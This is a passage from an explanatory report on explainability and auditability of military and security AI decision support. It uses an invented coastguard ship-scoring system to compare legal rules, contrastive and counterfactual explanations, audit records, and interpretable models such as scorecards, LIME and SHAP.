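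The strategy's passage on the "blockers" it would eliminate names data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Defense One (2026) went a little further than the text by counting responsible AI and ethical considerations among them. The grammar of the passage leaves it unclear whether testing is a blocker or something to speed up. This ambiguity matters more than the missing ethics language, because the bargain in paragraph 60 no longer holds if a military can't explain its systems and also cuts back on testing them.

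The principles were evidently still in use in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the 2021 guidance that put the principles into practice, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and added that it was not a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes her and gives the results of a survey of officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

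The Pentagon has few staff who might enforce the principles. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Some legislators seem to expect further changes to the principles. S.4697, a U.S. Senate bill on autonomous weapons, defines them "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the bill would keep using that version even if the department later changed it.

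Two other American documents are less relevant to buyers of decision support than their prominence suggests. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises it as requiring testing and the ability for humans to intervene. The second document, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered an update to the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so anyone who cites the directive should check the version. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear accountability but does not mention explanations.

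Newer Pentagon rules on records are more specific. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers how software is written, not the recommendations it makes, but a buyer could borrow the wording. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors supplying language models may also have to provide model or system documentation. This requirement is meant to police political bias, but the documents would also help a tester.

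### NATO and the voluntary standards

In 2021, NATO's members agreed six principles for AI, including "explainability and traceability". This principle commits them to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, with checks at NATO or national level. Despite its name, it doesn't entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular output. It is a political commitment, and each country decides what "appropriately" means. In March 2026, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body, published an AI handbook that lists opacity and limited explainability among the risks of military AI, but the handbook is advisory and doesn't add to the principle.

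NIST's four principles are much closer to what a commander needs, but they are voluntary, even for American agencies. ITU-T F.748.59, a December 2025 recommendation from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Buyers who want to rely on either document should copy the clauses they need into the contract and specify a test for each.

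### Sources and uncertainty in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies had rules about giving reasons well before the current interest in AI. The 2015 text of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express and explain their uncertainty, separate reported information from their own assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. These standards for analytic reports apply to each judgment and bind the analyst rather than the software, but an analyst who relies on a system's output can hardly meet them if the system supplies only a score.

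The directive also assigns percentage ranges to probability terms. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Ships A (0.62) and C (0.73) are therefore both "likely" to be in violation, while ship B (0.27) is "unlikely" to be. A screen that showed only the terms would not show the difference between A and C.

Confidence is separate from likelihood because it depends on the quality of the evidence. Under the directive, analysts should not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, since readers confuse the two. The coastguard's formula has no field for source quality, so it would give A a probability of 0.62 whether the evidence for its port call was a satellite photograph or a rumour. A system built for analysts therefore needs a field for the quality of each source.

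### Police and borders under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, regardless of whether the supplier is an arms company or a software firm. If a navy lent its ship-scoring software to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

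For policing and borders, the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as assessing the risk that a person entering the EU poses. Three of its articles bear on explanation:

- **Article 13** requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. The qualifier means that a system without such features does not automatically break the rule.
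- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the habit of relying on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it.
- **Article 86** gives a right to the person on the receiving end. Someone whom a decision based on a listed system significantly and adversely affects can ask the deploying organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national law can restrict this right.

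The invented coastguard system may well fall outside all three, because the relevant entries on the list concern people and the system scores ships. That could change if the coastguard added a sign for the captain's criminal record. Whoever maintains the formula should therefore know that a single new input can bring new legal duties.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's high-risk duties for policing and borders, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force six days before that date, and many guides to the Act still give the old dates. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it may not have been postponed with them, but it can have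 little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports a simpler rule at the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the US Coast Guard. Staff may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures. In practice, officers need to know the software's grounds for a search, because otherwise they can't show that their own are independent. A 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer permit even prohibited uses by waiver, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

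### The passenger-data ruling

The strongest judicial statement on unexplained matches came from the EU Court of Justice in June 2022, before the AI Act, in case C-817/19. EU law requires airlines to hand over passengers' booking records, and national units compare these with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights league challenged the scheme. The court upheld it but interpreted it narrowly.

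The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights on those criteria, without human intervention or review. It also objected that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to find out why a program had produced a match. That could deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court, because they would be unable to challenge the reason for the match.

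The judgment cites figures for 2018 and 2019 in which human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by automated matching had been wrongly flagged. The court required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria.

It also addressed the problem that explanations help wrongdoers. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at the administrative stage. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, and the passenger must be able to do the same except where state security is at stake. The coastguard could use the same staged disclosure for the owner of ship A.

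The ruling concerns passengers, so it would not govern ship inspections directly. By analogy, the coastguard's formula would pass, because its weights stay fixed until a person changes them. It would probably fail if the supplier's software refitted the weights every night and nobody reviewed the result. A large neural network that learns nothing after delivery is harder to judge. Its criteria don't change, which answers the first objection, but its matches might still be impossible to explain. The court discussed opacity in a passage on self-learning systems, so lawyers can argue either way about whether its remarks apply to a fixed network.

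The rules can now be sorted by what they demand:

| Rule | Reasons for one output | General understanding | Records | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Not guaranteed | Yes | Model and system cards, through the handbook | UK defence projects |
| US "traceable" principle | No | Yes | Yes | Pentagon staff, unless waived |
| NATO principle | No | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Member states, politically |
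| ICD 203 | Yes, for analysts' judgments | No | Sources | US intelligence analysts |
| NIST's four principles | Yes, or for the process | System's limits | No | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Only "where applicable" | Yes | Instructions on logs | Suppliers of high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | No | No | Organisations using listed systems |
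| Ruling C-817/19 | Yes, for passengers and courts | Yes | Enough for a court to review | EU passenger-data units |

### Does military AI need to be explainable?

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The concern is partly legal. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It is hard to see how anyone could do either with a weapon they don't understand. The position concerns a weapon's effects and does not require a readable account of every calculation.

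Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people expect too much of explanations. He notes that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and there is little more to explain. Where military systems do contain AI, it is generally simple enough to explain easily. Wood accepts that explanations of truly opaque systems help engineers design them and find faults. But he thinks the people who deploy these systems mainly need to predict when they will work, which soldiers can learn through training and practice, much as they learn to work with animals whose reasoning they cannot inspect. He also worries that explanations make systems seem safer than they are, which experiments would need to test. He is not against explainable AI, and his conclusion is close to paragraph 60 of JSP 936.

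I think Wood is largely right about weapons, but his argument transfers badly to decision support.

A soldier who releases a weapon has to predict what it will do. The coastguard commander already knows that the system has put A on the list, and has to judge whether A is one of the 38 in 100 that will turn out to be innocent.

Wood could reply that a well-trained commander knows the system's weaknesses, including broken aerials, and will ask about the aerial unprompted. This partly works with the coastguard's formula. Only two combinations of signs produce a score of 0.62, and both include a silent transponder and a new owner. A commander who had learned the weights could therefore infer those two signs from the score alone, but not whether the third was the port call or the cargo papers. With a large network, the commander couldn't infer any of the signs from the score.

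Learning by practice also requires feedback and a system that stays the same. A dog handler sees when the dog fails, but the coastguard doesn't find out which ships its system wrongly rejects, because nobody boards them. The Department of War wants to deploy its AI suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release, so American users may have to learn how a new model behaves several times a year.

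This suggests that predictability is a poor substitute for reasons when a person must judge one case at a time, though it doesn't prove that explanations improve decisions. The passenger-data ruling supports requiring reasons on a ground that Wood's argument doesn't cover, because a person who challenges a decision in court needs the reasons even if they didn't help the officer who made it.

### Turning a principle into a requirement

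The British principle that "relevant individuals" must "appropriately" understand a system's outputs is too vague to test. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide to the ministry's principles, says that understanding also includes training suited to the context, so a supplier could claim to comply by offering a half-day course. To make the principle testable, the buyer can take one row of the matrix of users and questions and add a pass mark. For the coastguard's commander, the result might read:

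For every ship it accepts or rejects, the system must show the commander which signs it counted and the source of each. For a rejected ship, it must also show whether the cause was a low score, the legal rule or a shortage of teams. For an accepted ship, it must also show any single sign whose removal would reverse the result. To test this, ten commanders with standard training each see 12 invented ships, for two minutes a ship, and write down why the system accepted or rejected each one and what would change the result. The system passes if at least 108 of the 120 answers are correct and no commander mistakes a legal exclusion for a low score.

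The numbers are illustrative, and a buyer should set them according to the harm a mistake would do. Legal exclusions have a separate condition because mistakes about them are worse than the others. A commander who wrongly thinks the system rejected B under a legal rule will stop looking for evidence and may miss a smuggler. If the commander thinks D merely scored too low, they may look for more evidence, find it, and send a team aboard a foreign state vessel.

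This test shows whether commanders understood the screen, but the buyer needs a separate test of whether what it showed was true. A supplier that believes its model can't meet the requirement should have to say so in its bid, where it may cite paragraph 60, and provide test results with sample sizes instead of reasons for the model's outputs. The buyer can then compare that bid with one for a simpler model before signing a contract. The contract should also require the supplier to repeat the test after each update, and name the one official who may waive it.

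## Answering "why this one" and "why not that one"

The clause drafted for the coastguard gives three possible causes for a rejection: a low score, the legal rule or a shortage of teams. A fourth is that the ship was never among the system's candidates, in which case it does not appear in a list of scored ships. A commander who asks "why not that one?" first needs to know which of the four applies, because the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

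"The system rejected it" is true in all four cases but doesn't explain any of them. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) compare a bank telling an applicant only that its algorithm returned a "no" to telling a child "because I said so". They count a reason as an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

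Suppose the commander is thinking of sending a team to B and asks why the system rejected it. "B's probability is 0.27" is true and relevant, but the commander can't act on it. "B shows two signs and needs three, and there is a gap in the record of its port calls" is more useful because the commander can see what an analyst could look for. The allowance for approximation covers rounding 0.622 to 0.62, but it shouldn't cover telling the commander that D scored too low, even though nobody boards D either way.

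### Four causes of rejection

| Cause | Example | What the answer must contain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never generated | A small boat that no sensor picked up | The area, period and sources the system searched, and anything it filtered out before scoring | Someone adds the boat by hand |
| Excluded by a rule | D, a foreign state vessel | The rule, and the evidence that it applies to D | Evidence that D is not a state vessel |
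| Score too low | B, at 0.27 | The signs present, absent and unknown, and the threshold | One more sign |
| Outranked | A, if one boarding team drops out | The ships ranked above it, the difference that decided the order, and the number of teams | Another team |

For the last row, suppose instead that an engine fails and the coastguard has only one boarding team left. The team goes to C, and the system now rejects A, although nothing about A has changed. If the screen showed "score too low", the commander might ask an analyst to work on A's record, when the useful step would be to borrow a team from the next station. A borrowed team would make no difference for B.

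A missing candidate is hardest to explain when the system never generated it, because the system then has no entry for it. The user must be able to enter a ship's name or position and learn that it is not on the list, and whether it lies outside the search area, a filter removed it, or no source reported it. The same applies to a flanking route that a planning system never scored.

A candidate can also fail for several reasons at once. EMYCIN reported only the first false clause of a rule, and a system that stops at the first failed test has the same fault. When only one team is left, B fails on its score, but with a third sign it would still rank below C. An analyst told only about the score could waste a night finding that sign. The system should therefore run all its tests and report every failure. Legal exclusions are the exception, because a high score displayed beside D could suggest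 that enough evidence would override the rule.

### Contrastive explanation

The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, is supposed to have replied that that was where the money was. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story to show how a "why" question can hide a comparison. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Krarup and colleagues take from Tim Miller's work on explanation in the social sciences the claim that "why" questions are typically of the form "why A rather than B?", where B is called the foil. (Miller has also led defence-funded research on explaining AI decisions to military commanders, according to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*.)

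A contrastive explanation gives only the differences between the option and its foil. For ship A the answer changes completely with the foil:

- Why A rather than B? Because A called at a listed port. Both ships have a silent transponder and a new owner, so those signs drop out.
- Why A rather than leaving the team in port? Because three signs together bring A's score to 0.5, above the threshold of zero.
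- Why C rather than A, when there is only one team? Because C's mismatched papers count for 1.5 and A's new owner counts for 1.0.

The silent transponder adds more to A's score than any other sign, so it would top a list of attributions, which measure how much each input moved the output. But it is not part of the reason for preferring A to B. A commander who asked about B and received that list would have to work out the answer by subtraction.

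There is some evidence that users do ask contrastive questions. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three automatically generated plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 of the total as contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Only 17 asked why the plan left an action out. Because the categories are all worded as contrasts, even a plain "why is this step here?" fits the most common one, so the total may overstate how often people had a definite alternative in mind. The low count for omitted actions suggests that users seldom ask about options they can't see.

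A system can't tell from a bare "why A?" which foil the user has in mind. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) cites an example of one question that needed different explanations in two contexts, and cautions that contrastive answers may not suit every question about a plan. For the coastguard, a sensible default is to compare A with the nearest rejected ship and with boarding no ship, and to let the commander choose another foil from the list.

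### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. In the ship formula, finding one means changing a sign and recalculating:

| Ship | Change | z | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Call at a listed port | 0.5 | 0.62 | Becomes eligible |
| B | Papers do not match draught | 0.5 | 0.62 | Becomes eligible |
| A | Transponder not silent | −1.5 | 0.18 | Rejected |
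| A | No call at a listed port | −1.0 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| A | No recent change of owner | −0.5 | 0.38 | Rejected |

Either change would make B eligible, but the coastguard has only two teams for A, B and C. With one extra sign, B would tie with A at 0.62, behind C. The invented system has no rule for ties, so nobody could say whether it would recommend A or B. With both extra signs, B's score would be 2.0 and its probability 0.88, so B would rank first and A would no longer be recommended. A supplier who calculates counterfactuals from the scoring formula alone will therefore sometimes predict a boarding recommendation that the full system would not make. The contract should require the supplier to rerun the whole system, including the rules and the ranking.

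A counterfactual also has to describe something that could have happened. Suppose B's track is complete except for a six-hour gap, and the nearest listed port was two days' sailing away. The formula still gives 0.62 if B called there, but B couldn't have, and an analyst would waste the watch looking for the port call. The screen should therefore offer only the mismatched papers. The formula doesn't include distances or sailing times, so the designer has to add these limits separately.

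Counterfactuals are easy to misread as claims about causes. A's probability would be 0.18 without the silent transponder, but this doesn't mean that the silence makes A a smuggler. Switching the transponder on would lower the probability without changing the cargo. The weights describe which signs accompanied violations on ships that the coastguard inspected in the past, and a sign can accompany a violation without causing it. It helps to word the explanation as a statement about the system, such as "The system would have rejected A if it had no record of silence". Wording such as "A is suspicious because it went silent" can lead the commander to assume a motive.

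### Asking a planner about the route it left out

When the commander asks "why not B?" about a ship, B already has a score. In planning, the alternative often has to be worked out after somebody asks about it, because a planner that has found one good route may never have worked out the others.

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed that the system should build the user's alternative plan and compare it with its own. The system follows its own plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserts the user's action, and plans again from there. Because the planner may undo that action and return to its original plan, Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding it to go back to the state before the action. It may still rejoin the original plan some steps later, in which case the answer is the difference in cost between the two paths.

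Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with two planetary rovers that share a survey. A user asks why Rover1 did not take a rock sample that the plan gave to Rover0. The system removes that action from Rover0's options and plans again, and the mission now lasts about 63 units of time instead of 53. This answers the question, but Rover1 now does all the work, and the user may well ask why. More replanning, some of it done by hand, shows that Rover0 can't reach the soil site and that only Rover1 carries the right camera, so the rock sample was the only useful job Rover0 could do. The user could not have learned this from the longer mission time alone and had to ask again.

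Krarup and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. The user asks a question, and the system translates it into a constraint such as "use this action" or "do this before that". The system adds the constraint to the planning problem, solves the new problem and shows both plans with the differences highlighted. The user can then add another constraint to the new plan or go back to the old one.

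Suppose a planner must minimise a supply ship's travel time while keeping risk, the estimated chance of an attack, at or below 0.10. It recommends an open-sea route that takes 9 hours at a risk of 0.05. The commander knows of a 6-hour route through a strait and asks why the planner didn't choose it.

The system adds the constraint "go through the strait", plans again and finds no plan, because the risk in the strait is 0.20. Reporting that no plan exists is true but not much help. To give a useful comparison, the system has to plan once more with the risk limit lifted, which shows that the strait would save three hours at twice the permitted risk. In the method that Krarup and colleagues define, any new plan must also satisfy the original problem, so user questions can tighten the limits but never loosen them. A buyer who wants the run without the risk limit therefore has to ask for it.

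The planner chose the longer route because the risk in the strait exceeds the limit, so the answer should state the limit and who set it. It should not say that the planner chose the route because it is safer, since the planner does not favour a route for being safer than the limit requires. If the risk in the strait fell to 0.10, the planner would switch to the strait, even though the open sea would still be half as risky. A commander with urgent medical supplies aboard may have good reason to want the limit raised, and needs to know whom to ask.

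Speed is a practical worry because each question requires solving a new planning problem. Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions on standard problems such as scheduling a space station's crew. The median extra planning time was under 4 seconds for every problem, but the worst case added 117 seconds, which would use nearly all of a commander's two minutes. For two of the crew problems, the planner found no plan within the time limit whenever a question removed an action. The screen should therefore distinguish "no plan found in the time allowed" from "no plan is possible". Fox and colleagues note that planners are typically poor at proving that no plan is possible.

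Sometimes the user's alternative is better, because planners often return a good plan without proving that it is the best. The system should then display the better plan as openly as it would a worse one. The user also can't express every alternative. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner share a vocabulary, so if the model contains nothing about waves, the commander can't ask for a route that avoids rough water.

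Once the supply ship has sailed, the question is whether its plan still holds. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software keeps a list of the facts its plan depends on. About 215 seconds into an inspection, the vehicle observed that two points on its route were not connected. The plan needed that connection at 401 seconds, so the software could report which fact had changed and which later step it ruled out, about three minutes before the vehicle would have got stuck. A similar list for the supply ship would include the risk on the open-sea route, with an alarm if that risk rose above 0.10.

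### "How sure are you?"

Besides A's probability of 0.62, a commander needs to know how many inspections the figure is based on, how good tonight's evidence is, and whether one mistake would reverse the result. The screen might show: "Likely to be in violation (0.62). Of 100 ships boarded with this score, 62 were. The port call rests on one unconfirmed report. If any of the three signs is false, A is not eligible." This display keeps the statement about the report separate from the statement of likelihood, as the American standard for intelligence analysts requires.

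A higher probability does not make a recommendation more robust. C has a probability of 0.73, but like A it has only three signs. Removing the silent transponder would lower C's probability to 0.27, and removing either the port call or the mismatched papers would lower it to 0.38. A commander who can confirm only one ship's evidence before the boats leave has no reason to assume that C's evidence does not need confirming.

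"What don't you know?" requires the system to keep three values for each sign: present, absent and unknown. The coastguard's formula has only two, so the gap in B's record of port calls doesn't affect its score. With the port call marked as unknown, B's probability lies somewhere between 0.27 and 0.62. Suppose an analyst thinks, given everything else about B, that there is a 30% chance it called at a listed port. Then:

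p = 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.62 ≈ 0.38

B would still be ineligible. The analyst would have to be about 65% sure of the port call to bring B up to 0.5, which is useful to know before ordering a satellite image. This calculation assumes that the coastguard fitted its formula to ships whose port calls it knew. If the old records had as many gaps as B's, the 0.27 already allows for some missed calls, and the analyst would be counting them twice.

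The system can report unknown values only for the signs it uses. It can't report that it ignores the weather, so the supplier should include that in a fixed list of things the system does not consider. The commander sees this list during training and can call it up during an operation.

### "How do I correct you?"

A commander can be right about a ship but have no way to tell the system. When the commander enters the report about A's broken aerial, the system should show the effect before anything changes. The sign should be set to "unknown", because a ship with a broken aerial has given no evidence either way. This would put A somewhat above the counterfactual figure of 0.18, which describes a ship that was transmitting normally. If the system allows only two values, the commander has to enter something slightly false.

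The correction should appear beside the original entry, with a name, a time and a reason, and should not overwrite it. Otherwise an investigator will later find two signs recorded for the ship and no explanation of why the system first put it forward.

Users also need to know what they cannot correct. A commander can dispute a sign, but evidence that D is not a state vessel should go to the legal adviser. One fruitless boarding is no reason to change a weight, since some ships with a probability of 0.62 are expected to be innocent. If commanders keep overruling recommendations for the same unlisted reason, such as rough seas, that is much better evidence that the formula needs another term.

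### Marking what secrecy withholds

Suppose an informer in the port told the coastguard that C's cargo papers are false, and the commander is not cleared to know about informers. If the system leaves that sign off the screen, the reasons it shows no longer support the recommendation. A silent transponder and a port call add up to 3.5, below the 4.0 needed for a recommendation, so the commander may reasonably conclude that the system made a mistake.

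A better answer discloses that information has been withheld: "One further sign counts towards this recommendation. You are not cleared to see its source. Without this sign, C would not be eligible. The duty intelligence officer has checked it." The commander learns that something is missing, that it was decisive, and whom to ask. Under the British directive, a team that withholds information is expected to provide an alternative route to understanding, and the officer's check partly does this.

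The marker protects the informer, but it may not hide the sign. A commander who knows the weights can work out that C's probability of 0.73 requires a total of 5.0, so the hidden sign must be worth 1.5. The only unlisted sign with that weight is the mismatched papers. Replacing the number with the word "likely" would help, because if C had a new owner instead of mismatched papers, its probability would be 0.62, which is also "likely". The ranking would still give a clue, since C would then only have tied with A. If the sign's existence is secret, the designers have to check what the score, the order and the remaining reasons reveal together.

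Replacing a reason with a harmless false one is worse than leaving it out. A commander told that C had changed owner might check, find that it hadn't, and overrule a sound recommendation.

### Answering the same questions months later

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard evidence on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, and several of them were worried about what anyone could find out after a strike. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He said that small changes in input can produce very different outputs in statistical systems, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how the more complex ones arrived at a recommendation.

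Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person who presses it may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge the recommendation. She wanted testing to cover whether people can trace decisions throughout a system's life. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include whether AI was involved, which the law does not currently require.

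Much of this stemmed from a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 168 people on the first day of the US–Iran war. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including its Maven Smart System, had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. In November, Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reported that Pentagon investigators had named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on Maven as contributing factors in the US air campaign.

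Each of those findings depends on a different record. To find flawed intelligence, an investigator needs the source of each input. To identify outdated imagery, the investigator needs the date each picture was taken as well as the date it arrived. Excessive reliance is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of what the user looked at and for how long. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for explainability and traceability in all systems used in military operations. These are separate demands, because a system can explain its output clearly to the user at the time without keeping that explanation for an investigator.

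The witnesses, as reported, did not list what a system should store. For the coastguard, the questions in this section imply the following:

- every candidate, including the rejected ones, with every test each one failed, and the area, period and sources the system searched
- each sign's value (present, absent or unknown), its source, when someone observed it and when the system received it
- the version of the formula, the threshold and the legal rule, and the number of teams available
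- each score and rank, exactly as calculated
- the screen as the commander saw it, including any marks for withheld material, and which further details the commander opened
- what the commander did, when and why, with any corrections
- what the boarding team found, and anything the coastguard later learned about ships it did not board

For a four-line formula, this is enough to repeat the calculation by hand. For a larger model, the supplier must also keep a working copy of the exact version and any random settings, so that an investigator can run it again on the same inputs. Those inputs must be exact, given Chapa's point about small changes. Rerunning a planner also requires its sequence of observations and actions, which Fox and colleagues call an execution trace.

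The system should store the explanation it displayed, even if it could regenerate it later. An update might change the wording or the alternative used for comparison, and the investigator needs to know what the commander read.

Outcomes are the part of the record most likely to go missing, because they arrive after everyone has moved on to another ship. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the commission that the Pentagon should collect data from its operations and review whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Military Times also reports that a review by the department's inspector general, released in May, found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm and that the senior committee responsible had stopped meeting. A buyer should therefore budget for someone to enter and read the outcomes, as well as for storage.

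## Choosing between built-in and post-hoc explanation

The reasons on the coastguard commander's screen are a built-in explanation, because they are the calculation itself. If a supplier offers a large neural network instead, someone has to run a second procedure to obtain reasons, which makes them a post-hoc explanation. The buyer has to choose between the two before signing a contract, because a network is hard to make readable after delivery.

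### Models that people can read

A scorecard gives each sign a whole number of points and adds them up. Doubling the coastguard's weights turns its formula into a scorecard: 4 points for a silent transponder, 3 for a listed port, 2 for a new owner and 3 for mismatched papers, with 8 points needed for boarding. A has 9 points, B has 6 and C has 10, so the decisions and the ranking stay the same.

Doctors have written scorecards by hand for decades. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes software that works out the points from data. The software looks for the scorecard with the lowest total of prediction error plus a penalty for each sign used. In the simplest version, a penalty of 0.01 means the software adds a sign only if that cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

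A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the system checks from the top until one applies. The coastguard's would be short: if the ship is a foreign state vessel, reject it; otherwise, if it shows at least three signs, accept it; otherwise, reject it. This list accepts the same ships as the formula but doesn't rank them, so it wouldn't show whether A or C should come first if only one team were free.

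A decision tree checks one condition at a time, and the path through the checks is the explanation. B's path might be "silent transponder, no listed port, new owner, papers match, reject". Trees express some patterns clumsily. For example, the rule list can state "at least three of the four signs" in one line, but a tree needs ten end points to represent it.

An additive model replaces a scorecard's fixed points with a curve for each input. An hour of transponder silence might add nothing to the score, while twelve hours might add 2.0. The system still adds up the contributions, so a user can see each one. A popular kind, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns its curves by combining many small trees. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that scorecards are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models. A buyer can therefore move to more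 flexible models in stages and still see what each input contributes.

Models with built-in explanations are readable only while they are small. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that no user can reasonably be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds of inputs matter.

### LIME and its local surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues devised LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model that takes inputs and returns outputs, even if the supplier keeps the inner workings secret. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a network's score for ship A, the software would:

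1. make many variants of A, each with some of its signs removed at random
2. run the network on every variant and record the scores
3. give each variant a weight that shrinks as it gets less like A
4. fit a short linear formula, called a surrogate, to the weighted results
5. display the terms of the surrogate as the explanation.

The variants are copies of a document with words missing, or of an image with patches greyed out. If the software ran LIME on the coastguard's own score, it would recover the weights 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, because that score is already linear.

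Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly irregular even close to the case. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the user that estimate. A contract could require both. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random variants also make LIME's explanations uncertain, so two runs on the same ship may give different reasons.

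### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them to divide up a model's output in a method called SHAP. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between ship A's score and the average ship's. How much an input adds can depend on which other inputs the calculation has already included, so the method averages over every possible order:

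φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. φᵢ is the attribution to input i, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have ship A's values and the others vary as they do across all ships. The second bracket is the change in this average when input i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

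Assume that the four signs are independent, that 20% of ships have a silent transponder, and that each of the other signs is present in 10% of ships. The average score is then −4 + 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.15 = −3.2. In a linear model, an input adds the same amount in any order, so the formula shrinks to the weight times the difference between the ship's value and the average value:

| | Built-in explanation | Shapley calculation | Shapley attribution |
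|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −4.0 | average score | −3.20 |
| Silent transponder | +2.0 | 2.0 × (1 − 0.2) | +1.60 |
| Listed port | +1.5 | 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) | +1.35 |
| New owner | +1.0 | 1.0 × (1 − 0.1) | +0.90 |
| Papers do not match | 0 | 1.5 × (0 − 0.1) | −0.15 |
| Score of ship A | 0.5 | | 0.50 |

Both columns are correct. The built-in explanation compares A with a ship that shows no signs, while the Shapley values compare it with the average ship. A's papers are in order, which makes it slightly less suspicious than average in that respect and accounts for the −0.15.

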